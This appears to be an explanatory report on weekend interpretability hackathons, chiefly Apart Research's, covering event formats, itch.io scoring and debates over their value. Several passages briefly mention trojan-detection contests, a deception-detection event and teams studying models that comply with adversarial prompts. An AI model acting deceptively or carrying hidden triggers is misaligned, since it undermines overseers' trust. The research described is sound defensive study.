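# Interpretability hackathons and weekend research sprints

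## What interpretability sprints are and which ones were held

An interpretability hackathon, or research sprint, is a weekend event where small teams try to find out how a neural network produces its output and then hand in a short report. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that works mainly online, has organised or supported most of the known events since November 2022, at first under the name "Alignment Jam". University groups and training programmes have run a few of their own.

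Programmers don't write a neural network's rules by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, but it doesn't explain how those numbers produce the network's behavior. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the work as reverse-engineering a model's computation into mechanisms that a person can follow. The survey attributes much of the concern about the safety and reliability of language models to how little anyone understands about their inner workings.

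*Join the interpretability research hackathon* describes the format of the first event. Teams of one to six people would spend a weekend on a project and submit a PDF report discussing their findings in the context of AI safety, for a prize of up to $1,000. The organisers hoped to attract mid-career professionals but let anyone join, including people who could not code. The schedule in Alignment Jam (2022) began at six on Friday evening, Central European time, with an introductory talk. It ended at seven on Sunday with an awards ceremony, after participants had spent four hours rating one another's projects. Organisers most often report the size of an event by its number of entries, meaning submitted projects.

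### Sprints, competitions and fellowships

Unlike a sprint, an interpretability competition lasts months and sets everyone the same problem, though it may offer similar prizes. The one for SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, ran from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024. MIT CSAIL (2024) published its rules and results. The organisers had planted twelve trojans, which are hidden faults that make a network give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears in a picture, in an image-recognition network. For each trojan, contestants had to produce ten machine-generated images that would reveal the trigger. The organisers would then show the images to 100 contractors, who had to pick the right trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the record to beat was 49%. The organisers listed four successful entries, one of which set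 a new record.

Each team in a sprint picks its own question, so two entries from the same weekend may have only the deadline in common. Someone has to use their judgement to rank them, whereas anyone can compare methods that were applied to the same problem and scored the same way.

Fellowships are more selective than sprints and give participants more help. Apart Research runs both as part of a three-stage sequence. Anyone can join the first stage, a 48-hour sprint. The later stages admit people whose earlier work the staff found promising. These are the Studio, which lasts four to six weeks, and the Fellowship, which lasts four to six months and includes mentoring toward a peer-reviewed paper.

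Some programmes are described as hackathons but have a different format. EleutherAI, an open research group, called its Summer of Open AI Research a "hackathon-style event", but it was effectively a short fellowship. Selected participants worked for weeks on 12 projects proposed by established researchers from EleutherAI, Cohere, Apart and elsewhere. More than 500 people applied, the organisers accepted 142, and 99 were still active at the end.

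### The basic concepts, through one example

Most entries at these events study transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. Given the unfinished sentence "I climbed the apple tree and picked", GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with " an". If "lemon" replaces "apple", it continues with " a". The right article depends on the word after it, but the model produces one token at a time, so it outputs the article before that word. At the January 2023 sprint, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo studied how the model gets the article right, and the organisers described their method in *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits*.

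Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. In the example, a head could carry information about "apple" forward to "picked", the position from which the model predicts the next token. The second is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each with a numerical activation that a researcher can read and overwrite. Miller and Neo found one MLP neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting " an".

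One of two standard ways to check a claim like that is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Researchers set the neuron to zero, run the apple sentence again, and see whether the score for " an" drops. If it does, the model was relying on that neuron. Zero can be an unnatural input for the rest of the network, and Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who judged the entry, considers it more principled to use the neuron's average or a random value from other text.

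Activation patching needs two prompts. The researcher runs the apple sentence and saves the activations, then runs the lemon sentence and overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the apple run. If the prediction shifts from " a" towards " an", that component carries at least part of the difference between the two sentences. Miller and Neo first used the logit lens, which converts the network's intermediate state into token scores before the last layer. This let them find the MLP layer where the gap between " an" and " a" was largest. They then patched whole layers, followed by single neurons.

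A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable task. For the apple sentence, a full circuit would include the components that bring "apple" to the right position, those that detect that the coming word starts with a vowel, and the neuron that raises the score of " an". Miller and Neo had found the last of these and wrote that they still lacked a full answer. Finding a neuron that matters for a prediction is therefore a much smaller discovery than finding a circuit, though entries of both kinds are called mechanistic interpretability.

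### Why the work fits into a weekend

Patching a model takes no training. A team runs an existing model a few hundred times with small changes, and if the model is small, a free browser notebook with a borrowed graphics processor is enough. Sprint teams have mostly chosen small models, with GPT-2 Large, at 774 million parameters, near the upper end. *Experiments in Superposition* (Thaman, Rigg and colleagues, 2023), an entry from a mid-2023 sprint, used two models of 21 and 33 million parameters that write simple children's stories. For another part of the entry, the team trained its own one-layer transformer on 25,000 addition problems.

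At the November 2022 event, Nanda gave a 90-minute introduction built around EasyTransformer, the library that later became TransformerLens, according to the organisers' *Results from the interpretability hackathon*. The library loads an open model and exposes its internal activations, so users can save and overwrite them with a few lines of code instead of a week of engineering. GreaterWrong's *Apart Research* listing includes a January 2023 tutorial on transformer interpretability "in 50 lines of code or less". The organisers also provided starter templates, and Alignment Jam (2023) referred participants without a research question to Nanda's list of more than 200 ideas.

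A team could begin on Friday night with a model, a toolkit and a problem that someone experienced thought worth solving. The tools do not shorten the time it takes to design a clean experiment. Thaman and colleagues also wanted to know whether the attention heads in a story model together perform more tasks than there are heads. They spent "a good amount of time" on the set-up but could not think of a workable test before the weekend ended.

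Sponsors have since given teams a wider choice of material. At Apart Research's November 2024 event, according to a participant's account in *Apart Hackathon* (2024), teams used a software kit from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. The kit let them read a model's activations as features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into separate, more readable parts. One team used these features to try to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones. By late 2025, Apart was also giving every team $400 of computing time from its partners.

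### The events

Apart's first four interpretability weekends fell within about nine months. The organisers' result posts give the numbers for the November 2022 and January 2023 events, and the second post, from 13 April 2023, invited readers to "interpretability hackathon 2.0" that weekend. The date of the fourth is less certain, but Thaman and colleagues labelled their entry "Alignment Jam #10 (Interpretability 3.0), 2023" and cited work from May of that year, which fits July. Judging from one entry, *π Benchmarks for safety*, the ninth jam was about safety benchmarks, so by then interpretability was one subject among several.

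Most later events had a partner and a narrower theme. *Join our Computational Mechanics Hackathon* announced a June 2024 weekend with the research groups PIBBSS and Simplex on computational mechanics, a framework for describing the structure in data and in a model's internals. Later that month, Apart and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, held an event on detecting deception. Only part of that event was interpretability research, since some teams looked inside models while others used only response times and word counts.

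The Goodfire weekend had in-person sites at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne (*Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon@EPFL*), and in Groningen (AISIG's *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*). In 2025, Apart Research held a weekend with Martian, a company that makes routers, which are programs that send each query to whichever language model suits it. That weekend had one site in San Francisco (Apart Research's *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon*) and a second site elsewhere (Trajectory Labs' *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon*). That September, ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers, ran a smaller event with Apart for members of LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London (ARENA, 2025). It ran from noon to six on two days, about a quarter of the hours of a usual sprint.

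There is little record of interpretability sprints outside Apart's series. AI Safety Melbourne held a two-day event at the University of Melbourne with the student group RAID and the research organisation Timaeus. *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* (2026) announced a weekend hackathon in June 2026 for an online interpretability community. SAIL's *Hack your way into LLMs* offered teams at EPFL five coding models and a set of adversarial prompts, and asked the teams to study what happens inside the models when they comply with an attacker.

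In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

| Dates | Event | Organisers | Sites | Sign-ups or attendance | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 November 2022 | Interpretability Hackathon | Apart, with Neel Nanda | Online and 5 (Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn, Atlanta) | 147 sign-ups, about 70 submitters | 25 |
| 20–23 January 2023 | Mechanistic interpretability | Apart, with Neel Nanda | Online and 11 | – | 15 |
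| 14–17 April 2023 | Interpretability 2.0 | Apart | – | – | 9 |
| Probably July 2023 | Interpretability 3.0 | Apart | – | – | – |
| 7–8 October 2023 (year inferred from weekdays) | Melbourne hackathon | RAID, Timaeus, AI Safety Melbourne | 1 | – | – |
| 1–2 June 2024 | Computational mechanics | Apart, PIBBSS, Simplex | – | – | – |
| June 2024 | Deception detection (partly interpretability) | Apart, Apollo Research | Online and several | 189 "participants" | 21 |
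| 22–24 November 2024 | Reprogramming AI Models | Apart, Goodfire | At least 2 (Lausanne, Groningen) | – | – |
| 30 May–1 June 2025 (year inferred from weekdays) | Router interpretability | Apart, Martian | At least 2 | 15 at the Trajectory Labs site | – |
| 13–14 September 2025 | ARENA 6.0 hackathon | ARENA, Apart | 1 (London) | – | – |
| 5–7 June 2026 (scheduled) | Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4 | An online interpretability community | Online | – | – |
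| Undated | Hack your way into LLMs | SAIL | 1 (Lausanne) | – | – |

For the November 2022 hackathon, the best-documented event in the table, the Alignment Jam page lists 24 submissions, while the result post and Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* page give 25. A late or withdrawn entry would explain this minor difference.

Which people an organiser counted matters more. About 70 of the 147 people who signed up in November 2022 ended up on a submission. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* reports 101 sign-ups and 11 entries for a 2024 Apart weekend on AI safety start-ups. *Running the Bogota hub*, by the local organiser, gives the clearest breakdown, for one site of a later Apart event that covered Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and drew 216 entries in all. At that site, 179 people applied, 33 turned up on the Friday and 25 of those submitted a report,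 so nearly all the drop came before the event began. The 189 "participants" in the deception detection event average nine per entry, but the winning teams had two to five members, so that figure probably includes many people who registered and never submitted anything.

The number of sites is also a poor guide to the number of entries. The Alignment Jam page lists a location for 14 of the 15 January 2023 entries. Six came from people online and eight from six places, so at least four of the eleven sites produced no entry.

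The organisers do not explain in their accounts why entries fell from 25 to 15 to 9 over the first three events. One possible cause is the narrower subject. The November event accepted all kinds of interpretability work, including work on image networks and game-playing agents, while the January call was limited to mechanistic work. The minimum team size also rose from one person in November to two in January, with the maximum still six, which would turn some solo entries into joint ones even if attendance did not drop. People may also have grown tired of the events after three weekends in five months. Without sign-up figures for January and April, it is impossible to tell which of these explanations is right, or even whether fewer people came. The 2024 deception detection event drew 21 entries, which is some evidence against a steady decline in the number of entries Apart's events could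 attract.

Apart Research held a language-model hackathon before its first interpretability weekend, and GreaterWrong lists later ones on AI testing, oversight and democracy. Apart Research's *Apart Sprints* lists six sprints dated between October 2025 and April 2026, none of which has interpretability as its theme. Apart Research counted more than 5,000 participants, 45 hackathons and 485 submitted reports by November 2025. Another of its pages, from about January 2026, gives totals of more than 6,000 participants and 55 events.

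Ten more events in about two months is a faster pace than Apart's published schedule, so the later total probably includes smaller gatherings. The 485 reports cover all subjects. The first three interpretability weekends produced 49 of them, about a tenth, and the number from later interpretability weekends is unknown.

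## How a weekend ran and how entries were judged

In November 2022, participants split into teams after Neel Nanda's opening talk and began work at 7:30 on Friday evening, with a free dinner at the local sites. Any local machine-learning or AI safety group could set up a site. Participants at home met in GatherTown, an online space where people move an avatar around a map and talk to whoever is nearby. Reports were due early on Sunday afternoon, which gave teams about 43 hours.

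Few participants are likely to have worked for most of that time. Participants in Apart's earlier language-model hackathon worked an average of 17 hours. The organisers told newcomers that they could arrive late or work for only a few hours and still submit.

In January 2023 the organisers streamed the talk live. The published schedule again ended at 7:00 on Sunday evening, but the submission page stayed open until 4:15 on Monday morning, Central European time. Teams therefore had 59 hours from opening to deadline, compared with 44 in November. Joseph Miller and Clement Neo submitted *We Discovered An Neuron* 93 seconds before the deadline.

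### What teams started from

Nanda wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for the January event. He advised participants to watch his video on transformers, skim the demonstration notebook for his TransformerLens library, copy it into a free online notebook and pick a problem from his list. He told them to avoid all technical set-up. He had graded the problems by difficulty, and thought a weekend team could make progress on any problem in the easiest grade and perhaps on some in the next.

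He also told teams what to expect from each kind of problem. Someone who could barely code could read the texts that most strongly activate a neuron, guess what it responds to, and test the guess by typing in new text. A team that trained a small model on an algorithmic task had the best chance of a complete answer, because it would know from the start what the model was supposed to compute. He told teams not to expect to finish anything on language models, even toy ones with one to four layers. He also warned them about the tiny models that researchers use to study superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, because he thought it was easy to find something striking in them that had no bearing on real models.

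Nanda accepted that a weekend is too short to learn the prerequisites properly. He counted a weekend spent entirely on learning as a success, so a team could succeed by his standard without submitting anything worth a prize.

In January the organisers supplied a report template. The submission form asked for the team's career stage and whether anyone wanted to work towards publication.

### Participants as reviewers

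After the deadline, participants reviewed one another. Alignment Jam listed five criteria for November:

- ML safety: how well the team argued that its result helps with alignment and with understanding neural networks
- Interpretability: whether the team had a new method or an important result
- Novelty: whether the result was new and surprising
- Generality: whether the team had tested more than one or two prompts
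- Reproducibility: whether others could easily repeat the work, and whether the reviewer expected the results to hold up

Safety counted double, so it was meant to make up a third of the total. Reviewers had to rate five assigned entries before they could choose any for themselves.

The assigned queue is a standard feature of itch.io, the video-game site that hosted the early sprints. According to *Hosting a game jam*, the site's guide for organisers, the queue stops popular entries from collecting all the votes, helps every entry reach a minimum number, and makes cheating easier to spot.

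The organisers reported 1,085 ratings in *Results from the interpretability hackathon*. Itch.io shows 217 because the site counts one person's five scores for an entry as a single rating. Each entry therefore received about 8.7 reviews on average, which is the more relevant figure for judging. If each of the roughly 70 people behind the entries had rated five entries, there would have been 350 reviews. Either many of them skipped the reviewing or only the account that submitted each entry could vote, which is a setting itch.io offers.

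By April 2023 the average had fallen to 3.6 reviews per entry, with 32 reviews for nine entries. A likely cause is that in November everyone reviewed in one sitting before the awards, whereas in April people had to come back to it after the weekend. Lack of time doesn't explain the fall, since reviewers had three and a quarter hours on a Sunday afternoon in November and almost nine days in April. The smaller size of the April event doesn't explain it either, because if one person from each team had rated five entries, the average would have been five at an event of any size.

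### Working through one score

When an entry has few reviews, itch.io lowers its score. If *n* is the number of reviews the entry received and *m* is the median number across the event, the formula is:

adjusted score = average score × √(min(*n*, *m*) / *m*)

An entry with at least the median number of reviews keeps its average score, while an entry with fewer reviews has its average reduced. One April 2023 entry averaged 4.333 stars for ML safety from three reviewers, when the median was four reviews. Multiplying 4.333 by √(3/4) gives 3.753, the score that itch.io published. The reduction moved the entry from first to third on safety and from third to fifth overall.

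The guide for organisers covers only the plain averages, though each submission page has a note saying that the score depends on the median number of ratings. The published scores fit the formula. The review counts implied by the other April scores, added to these three, total the 32 that itch.io recorded. In November, the safety score of an entry with eight reviews fell from 2.750 to 2.593, which is what the formula gives if the median was nine.

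In January, *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, by Bagiński and Kolly, had three reviews and kept its full average. Under the same formula, the median number of reviews therefore can't have been above three, so at least half of the January entries had three or fewer. Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer's entry, *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, had seven.

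| Event | Entries | Reviews | Average per entry | Median | Time for reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, interpretability | 25 | 217 | 8.7 | 9 | 3¼ hours |
| January 2023, mechanistic interpretability | 15 | – | – | 3 or fewer | – |
| March 2023, AI governance | 47 | 68 | 1.4 | 1 | 2½ days |
| April 2023, interpretability | 9 | 32 | 3.6 | 4 | Almost 9 days |

The formula pulls the score of an entry with few reviews towards zero, so the entry is penalized because few people happened to open it. Some adjustment makes sense, since an average of three opinions is less reliable than an average of nine, but a more usual correction would pull the score towards the average of all entries. The formula also has no effect when every entry has few reviews. At the governance event in March 2023, a single five-star review could give an entry a share of first place on a criterion.

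Even with four reviewers, the median number, one strict reviewer who marks an entry a star lower on everything reduces its overall score by a quarter of a star. In April, four of the eight gaps between neighbouring entries were smaller than that.

### The judges had the last word

Nanda and Esben Kran, one of Apart's organisers, made the final choice of winners in November, and Nanda made it in January. Participants' scores did not decide the prizes. Each event had four winners and $2,200 in prizes.

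The judges' choices differed greatly from the participants' scores. In November, participants ranked one entry first for safety and joint first for both interpretability and generality, but the judges did not include it in the four they chose. With safety counted double, its scores average 3.8, against 3.3 for the judges' first choice. In January, participants ranked Miller and Neo's entry eleventh out of 15 for both safety and generality, but Nanda gave it first place.

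The double weight for safety may never have had much effect on the results. The November results on itch.io are sorted by safety score and have no overall score, which is how the site displays results when the host marks one criterion as primary. By April, entries had an overall score, which was the unweighted average of the five criteria.

A prize at these events is therefore mostly evidence that one or two experienced people liked the work. Their opinion may well be worth more than that of a handful of other participants, who were all competing for the same money and many of whom were new to the field. The site's guide warns organisers to be careful about who can vote when there is a prize. There is no sign of vote manipulation at either event, and it would have gained a team little because the judges decided the winners.

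Kran also competed. In January he entered *TraCR-Supported Mechanistic Interpretability* with Bart Bussmann, John Litborn and Elliot Davies. Four people reviewed the entry, which came first for both safety and novelty but did not win a prize. The organisers' result post names only Nanda as a judge that time, though an anonymous judge did suggest that Bagiński and Kolly work with someone from Kran's team. Itch.io never publishes individual votes, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers knew whose entry they were scoring or how far they agreed.

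### What a reviewer could check

A November reviewer who rated only the five assigned entries had at most 39 minutes for each. That's enough time to read a short report and skim the code, but hardly enough to get someone else's notebook running and try it on new prompts.

An expert can still catch a lot by reading an entry, without running any code. Nanda noticed that a November entrant had altered words that came after the point being measured, which can't affect the measurement in a model that processes text from left to right. A judge told Kran's team that its report did not support a claim about redundant attention layers.

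Nanda sometimes went further and checked results against data that the teams had not supplied. In January, he compared two results with his own records of the text that most strongly activates particular neurons, as his comments in *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits* show. The records supported Miller and Neo's finding about the " an" neuron. They also showed that a neuron in Michelle Lo's entry responded to something much narrower than her automated method had described.

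In his comments on the eight winning entries, Nanda never mentions rerunning a team's experiment or trying its method on new prompts. He may have done either without saying so, but he only guessed at whether one figure in the pronoun entry was inflated, and he asked for someone to replicate Miller and Neo's result on other models. He also asked Miller and Neo how many things they had tried, which is hard to learn from a finished report. The number matters because a team that searches through thousands of neurons will find a few that look meaningful by chance.

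The reproducibility score doesn't fill the gap, since a reviewer could give five stars just for expecting the results to hold up. In January, Miller and Neo's entry tied for the top score, 4.4, with Heimersheim and Ng's *Trafo Mech Int on the web!*, a web app for drawing standard interpretability plots. One judge praised Heimersheim and Ng for putting the code online. Another enjoyed the app but didn't know how to compare it with other entries, because it wasn't really research.

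Judges can be much stricter when a contest lasts for months and has known answers than at a sprint, where nobody knows the right answer to a team's question in advance. Under the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers rejected any submission whose results they could not reproduce from the code provided. They also hid four further trojans without revealing the triggers, so that they could mark each guess right or wrong. Of the five successful entries, two identified all four triggers, two identified three, and one identified one.

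### The blog post, the Studio and the Fellowship

After the hackathon, Apart Research gives each invited team 13 to 15 days to turn its entry into a blog post, which is also its application to the Studio. The Studio's staff review the post, send comments and decide whether to admit the team. The team then makes final edits and publishes the post.

Apart wants a clear improvement on the weekend version. It asks teams to find the most similar earlier work and explain how theirs differs, and to add more samples, an analysis of uncertainty and a list of limitations. More samples can show that an effect in a rushed report was a fluke, and a search for earlier work can show that someone had already found it. Apart also warns teams against trying to improve their methods, because they are likely to take on more than they can finish. A team could therefore keep a flawed design and only improve its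 statistics. The instructions don't require anyone outside the team to rerun the experiment.

Participants who continue spend about four weeks writing a research proposal, possibly as part of a funding application. Apart Research describes the work as self-driven. Participants book feedback sessions when they want them and fill in a short weekly progress form. Apart may then invite the teams with the most suitable proposals to the Fellowship.

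The staff choose people as much as results. They use the blog post to judge how clearly someone writes, and the proposal to test whether research suits them. For the Fellowship, they look for commitment, good remote teamwork and enough free time. They may invite someone reliable to join another team even if they turn down that person's own proposal. A project can also end at any stage because its members have jobs or exams, so a team stopping is weak evidence against its finding.

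### Judging in 2026

By 2026 Apart had replaced the participants' vote with a large panel of judges, at least at its bigger events. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) described the plan for an April weekend that Apart organised with two partners. They expected more than 100 teams. More than 40 judges from biosecurity and AI safety organisations would score the entries on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity of presentation.

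The description of this biosecurity event was written before it took place, so it shows what the organisers intended. Rigour had become a separate criterion, while generality and reproducibility were no longer named. Outside specialists know more than rival contestants and have less reason to mark an entry down, but there may not be more of them for each entry. With 40 judges and 100 entries, each judge would have to score about eight entries to give every team three reviews, which is close to the early 2023 level. The sponsors of the four tracks supplied both mentors and judges, so a judge might have scored a team that a colleague had helped.

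The organisers planned to review every submission for information that could help someone cause harm, and to hold back code or data that made misuse easier. The interpretability weekends had no obvious need for this check. The organisers also ruled out tracks that would have directly tested the limits of biosafety measures.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give the prizes as $6,000, while the public announcement, *AIxBio Hackathon*, offered $4,000. Perhaps a sponsor joined between the two. The top teams would also receive an invitation to Apart's Fellowship or a fast track into one at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and the organisers proposed that three of them present posters at a biosecurity workshop. Similarly, after a January 2026 event on AI manipulation, the organisers invited the best teams to present at a workshop in Paris the following month. A poster session shows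 the work to specialists who did not help run the sprint. Early winners could reach such specialists only by writing up their results themselves.

The older way of judging is still used elsewhere. The organisers of *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* planned to use itch.io's default voting system for the June 2026 event, with bragging rights as the only prize.

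## The rival views of what sprints are worth

Some supporters of sprints think the weekends teach newcomers to do research, others think they start projects that grow into papers, and others see them as a cheap way to find talented people. Sceptics worry that sprints mostly yield preliminary results that nobody has replicated, tested more widely or peer-reviewed. Supporters have written far more than sceptics, but much of their writing was in funding applications or comments on a fundraiser.

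### A way into research without credentials

A research fellowship may require someone to move to another city or interrupt a career before they know whether the work suits them. Apart Research argues that a weekend sprint lets them find out without doing either. It also says it disregards CVs when choosing people for its later stages.

Felix Michalak put the case most strongly in a comment on Apart Research's 2025 fundraiser. He wrote that AI safety is elitist because the field has little money and needs much of it for salaries that attract people from other careers. He said this leaves undergraduates almost no entry points, and that Apart was the only organisation he knew of that would support anyone serious. Abby Lupi, an early-career researcher without a graduate degree, wrote that she had thought contributing to research was out of reach.

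Participants also say they learned by finishing something. Lucie Philippon counted her sprint reports as her first publications, and Eitan Sprejer pointed out that a weekend project gives people something to show when they apply for research internships. Joseph Miller, whose team won the January 2023 event, first learned about mechanistic interpretability at the hackathons. In a testimonial printed by Apart Research, he said they "substantially accelerated / partly caused" his move into full-time research. Chris Mathwin thought he had learned significantly more than he would have by spending the time elsewhere, though he could only guess how much that would have been.

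Local organisers like the format because it lets them run events they would struggle to prepare alone. Renan Araujo worked for Condor Camp, a programme that looks for AI safety talent among Brazilian university students. In a comment on Apart Research's 2023 funding application, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, he explained that his team had considered holding a hackathon but did not have time to write good research questions and find speakers and mentors. Apart supplied these for a weekend on AI governance with about 30 participants. Erin Robertson, who hosted three events in London, valued being able to offer technical work without doing much mentoring herself. The organiser in *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* had never attended a hackathon before. This outside support makes sprints easy to spread, but beginners at some sites may have no experienced researcher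 in the room to tell them when an experiment has gone wrong.

At least 14 people left favourable comments on the 2025 fundraiser. People who found a sprint a waste of time had little reason to visit a page asking for donations, and Apart chose the testimonials in its applications. The comments are good evidence that some people benefited, but they can't show how many.

Apart's account of whom it helps most also differs from that of Michalak, who had undergraduates in mind. Anyone can enter a sprint, but Apart's late-2024 application said that it targets senior professionals. In the 2025 forum discussion *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, Apart's leadership rejected the idea that the organization is an undergraduate talent pipeline and said that most of its impact comes through technical people closer to mid-career.

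### Ideas that grow into papers

Apart Research asks its participants to run pilot experiments during the weekend, rather than present experiments they have already run, as people do at an academic workshop. It says the results can be of surprisingly high quality. A failed pilot takes up only a weekend, and the organisers can then reserve months of mentoring for the ideas that seem promising. The argument holds even if the average entry is not good, so long as a few are good enough to justify the effort spent on the rest. Apart adds that it can set up a programme on a new subject within weeks, even where experienced mentors are scarce.

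Araujo, who also gave money to the project, was "less sure" about the quality of the work. He wondered whether Apart was wrong to focus on publishing projects that might not be very good. But he added that peer reviewers provide outside criticism and that the prospect of a paper motivates participants. Esben Kran of Apart replied that people underrate academic publishing as a way to develop research, since it imposes deadlines and leaves a team with code, a project website and a conference talk as well as a paper.

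Araujo also asked for someone with more technical expertise to assess the projects. Kran referred readers to the published work and said the judges had generally been pleasantly surprised by the quality, given how short the events were. This is an organiser's summary of other people's opinions, and the judges were comparing the entries with what they expected from a weekend. The other two funders didn't offer a technical assessment either. Yashvardhan Sharma said he was mostly deferring to Araujo, and Anton Makiievskyi had heard great things about Kran. Their support is therefore weak evidence of the research's quality.

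In early 2024, Apart Research called its sprints "research incubators" and cited the more than 200 projects they had produced. That figure counts what teams submitted at the end of a weekend. To judge whether the ideas developed further, we need the conversion rate, which is the share of entries that became papers.

### What partner organisations want

A partner organisation may get what it needs from a sprint even if no entry becomes a paper. Apart Research offers organisations a way to see what ideas and people a topic attracts without running their own fellowship.

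METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, collected test tasks over a weekend in March 2024. By Apart's count, 168 participants produced 230 ideas, 108 written specifications and 28 implementations. Those 28 implementations could still be a useful result for METR, which needed many tasks and could try out an implementation by running it, whereas a claim about what a neuron does is much harder to check.

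The Cooperative AI Foundation wanted material for a report on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Its event drew more than 150 sign-ups and 21 submissions. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, praised the event's organisation and turnout, and said that everyone he had spoken to enjoyed taking part. In the feedback Apart quoted, he does not mention the quality of the submissions, although Apart counts two contributions to the report.

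Apart also says that the 2024 interpretability weekend tested Goodfire's tools. A toolmaker can learn from a team that gets stuck, even if the team's report has no research value. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who organised several of the Paris events, wrote on Manifund, a website where donors discuss and fund projects, that Apart had helped him experiment with ideas quickly.

### A cheap filter

Apart says it has built "a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit". It would rather give substantial help to a few promising people than take everyone through all three stages, and it calls "off-boarding" people after a sprint or the Studio "a feature". It reasons that mentors are scarce and that a finished piece of work is better evidence about someone than a CV. Apart adds that those who stop still leave with research experience and a report they can show.

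This was also the main reason Araujo gave for his support. He thought sprints made an outsized contribution to the search for talent, and that research quality was not their main value. Because the events are shared, the same mentors and judges can review the best projects from around the world, and local groups don't each have to recruit their own. Segerie, who had organised other hackathons before he came across Apart's, found Apart's format "vastly more effective" at converting talent for the effort involved.

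A weekend tests only some of the abilities that research needs. Apart says its method selects for teams that can iterate fast, but an interpretability researcher also has to spend a long time trying to refute their own result. A sprint also ranks teams rather than individuals, so a weaker researcher may advance because of a strong teammate. Staff at the Studio and the Fellowship can correct some of these selection mistakes because they see people work for weeks or months. But they don't see the good researchers who were turned away after one bad weekend, and the organisers won't discover those mistakes unless they track the people they rejected.

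### Unchecked results and lost time

No named critic appears to have made a full public case against interpretability sprints. In the 2025 forum discussion, people speculated about why funders had not given Apart more. One guessed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, preferred to spend on people later in their careers. The replies did not criticize the quality of the entries.

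It is hard to tell from funders' decisions whether they think sprints are worthwhile. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons, but its public description gives the grants' purpose without assessing the results. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected Apart's application in 2025. Apart says that the fund was short of money and that the person handling the application had rated it second-highest among their grants.

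The best arguments for the sceptical view come from Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who criticised the wider field of mechanistic interpretability in 2023. He objected that researchers relied on hand-picked examples and searched through many parts of a network without allowing for how many hypotheses they had tried. He also said they chose toy tasks that a person could have solved with a simple program, and used methods that needed too much expert labour to scale. In his view, the work had produced few tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives.

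Casper was criticising well-known papers, not sprint entries, but he thought the problems especially important because of large efforts to bring junior researchers into the field. Sprints are one such effort. A team with two days has more reason than a laboratory to choose a small model and stop at the first striking result. In much of machine learning, a bad idea soon fails on a public benchmark, but no standard test shows whether someone has correctly explained a network's internals. A plausible mistake can therefore last until somebody looks for it, and few people have a reason to check a weekend report.

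Defenders of toy problems reply that researchers can use them to try out immature methods with few resources and discard whatever fails on larger models. Casper accepted exploratory work, but wanted it to take up less of the field's effort and wanted researchers to be honest that it was exploratory. A sprint report labeled as a pilot meets the second condition. Christopher Potts of Stanford defends interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, but he too urges researchers to study problems that matter, not only toy problems that show off a method.

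The disagreement does not separate sprint participants from outsiders. Casper and Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved problems, with Miller and Stefan Heimersheim, who both entered the January 2023 sprint.

The complaint about lost time is weaker for the sprint itself than for the follow-up work. A participant who would otherwise have had a free weekend gives up little research. The loss is much greater if a team spends another four to six months on a question it chose on a Friday night, with mentors who could have been helping someone else. Whether this is a waste depends on how good the alternative was, and none of the people quoted here has compared the two.

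### The risks Apart named

Apart's funding applications include a section on how the project might fail. These are the risks that bear most on the sprints.

| Application | Risk | Apart's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Apart Research, mid-2023 | A project helps someone commit a crime or advances AI capabilities | Mark and retract unsafe projects (two major cases by then) |
| Apart Research, early 2024 | Newcomers spend too much time on fruitless research | Mentors keep discussing and evaluating the projects |
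| Same | Apart chooses less useful or even harmful topics | Outside feedback and peer review |
| Same | Talented people lose their motivation and leave the field | Anonymous feedback, adjustable deadlines and clear warnings about rejection |
| Same | Apart picks the wrong people for the Fellowship | Better evaluation and a trial phase |
| Apart Research, late 2024 | Participants' careers benefit little | More follow-up and introductions, and tracking of placements |
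| Apart Research, 2025 | The hackathons produce fewer and fewer new ideas | Work with laboratories and move to neglected topics |
| Same | Quality is uneven between early-career and mid-career participants | Systematic measures for evaluating participants |

An applicant has good reason to pair every risk with a remedy, so the lists probably understate Apart's doubts. They still include much of the sceptical view, and the 2025 worry about novelty is a doubt about the sprints' value as a source of ideas. None of the four applications lists the risk that a published finding is wrong. The 2025 application mentions opportunity cost, but it means what is lost by moving too slowly while AI advances, whereas the sceptics worry that people move too fast.

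### Where the views conflict

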